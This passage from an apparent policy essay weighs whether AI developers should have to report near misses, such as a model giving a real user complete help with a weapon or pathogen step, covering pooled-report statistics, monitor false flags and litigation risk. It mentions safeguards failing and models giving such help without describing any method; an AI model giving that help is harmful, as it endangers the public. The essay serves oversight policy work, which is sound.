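Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at companies' safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". This is a little too strong now that outside groups and government institutes have had some access, but it is still roughly true of live traffic, where often only the user and the company know that a safeguard failed.

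### Whether companies should have to report near misses

A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The argument for making companies report near misses is that they happen earlier and far more often than injuries. If one complete answer in 1,000 led to an injury, a government that waited for an injury would, on average, wait through about 1,000 such answers. American aviation already collects reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where pilots can describe their own mistakes, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

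Pooling reports also reveals problems that no single company can see. Suppose that five companies' models share a weakness. Each company expects 0.1 harmful answers a month and reviews its release decision after two in the same month, but the true rate for each is 0.5. Under the Poisson model used earlier for triggers, a single company would wait about 11 months on average for its review. A government office that combined the five companies' reports and acted on four in a month would wait about four months. If the original estimates were right, the office would have a 0.2% chance of a false alarm each month, compared with 0.5% for a single company. The calculation assumes that all five companies describe the weakness similarly enough for someone to count their reports together.

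The arguments against requiring companies to report near misses to the government are practical. If every flag from a monitor counted as a near miss, the government would receive thousands of mistaken reports a day and read almost none of them. Useful reports would also describe methods that work, and a government database of ways to get AI models to help with pathogens would be a very attractive target for theft. To limit that risk, the office receiving the reports could ask only for the type of failure and how often it occurs, and leave the transcript with the company until an official with clearance needs it.

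The harder objection is that a duty to report near misses would create many more records that plaintiffs could try to use against companies. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI's own system flagged the account and its staff discussed it. A company that had never looked would have been easier to defend, although its users would have been no safer. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records requests, but it doesn't say that plaintiffs can't obtain them for a lawsuit.

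Lawmakers could protect the report itself but still give courts access to the underlying conversations and decisions, so that a company couldn't hide evidence by reporting it. Injured people could still sue, and the company would at least be no worse off for having written to the regulator.

A narrow reporting duty would avoid most of the flood of reports. A developer would have to report when a real user gets complete, usable help with a step that its threat model lists as an obstacle to a weapon, even if no one is hurt. It would also have to state whether its testers had found the method before release. If the company's estimate is right, the microbiologist's attack would lead to a few reports a year at most. But a company with a vague threat model would have fewer steps to report on, so the regulator would need to see the threat model too.
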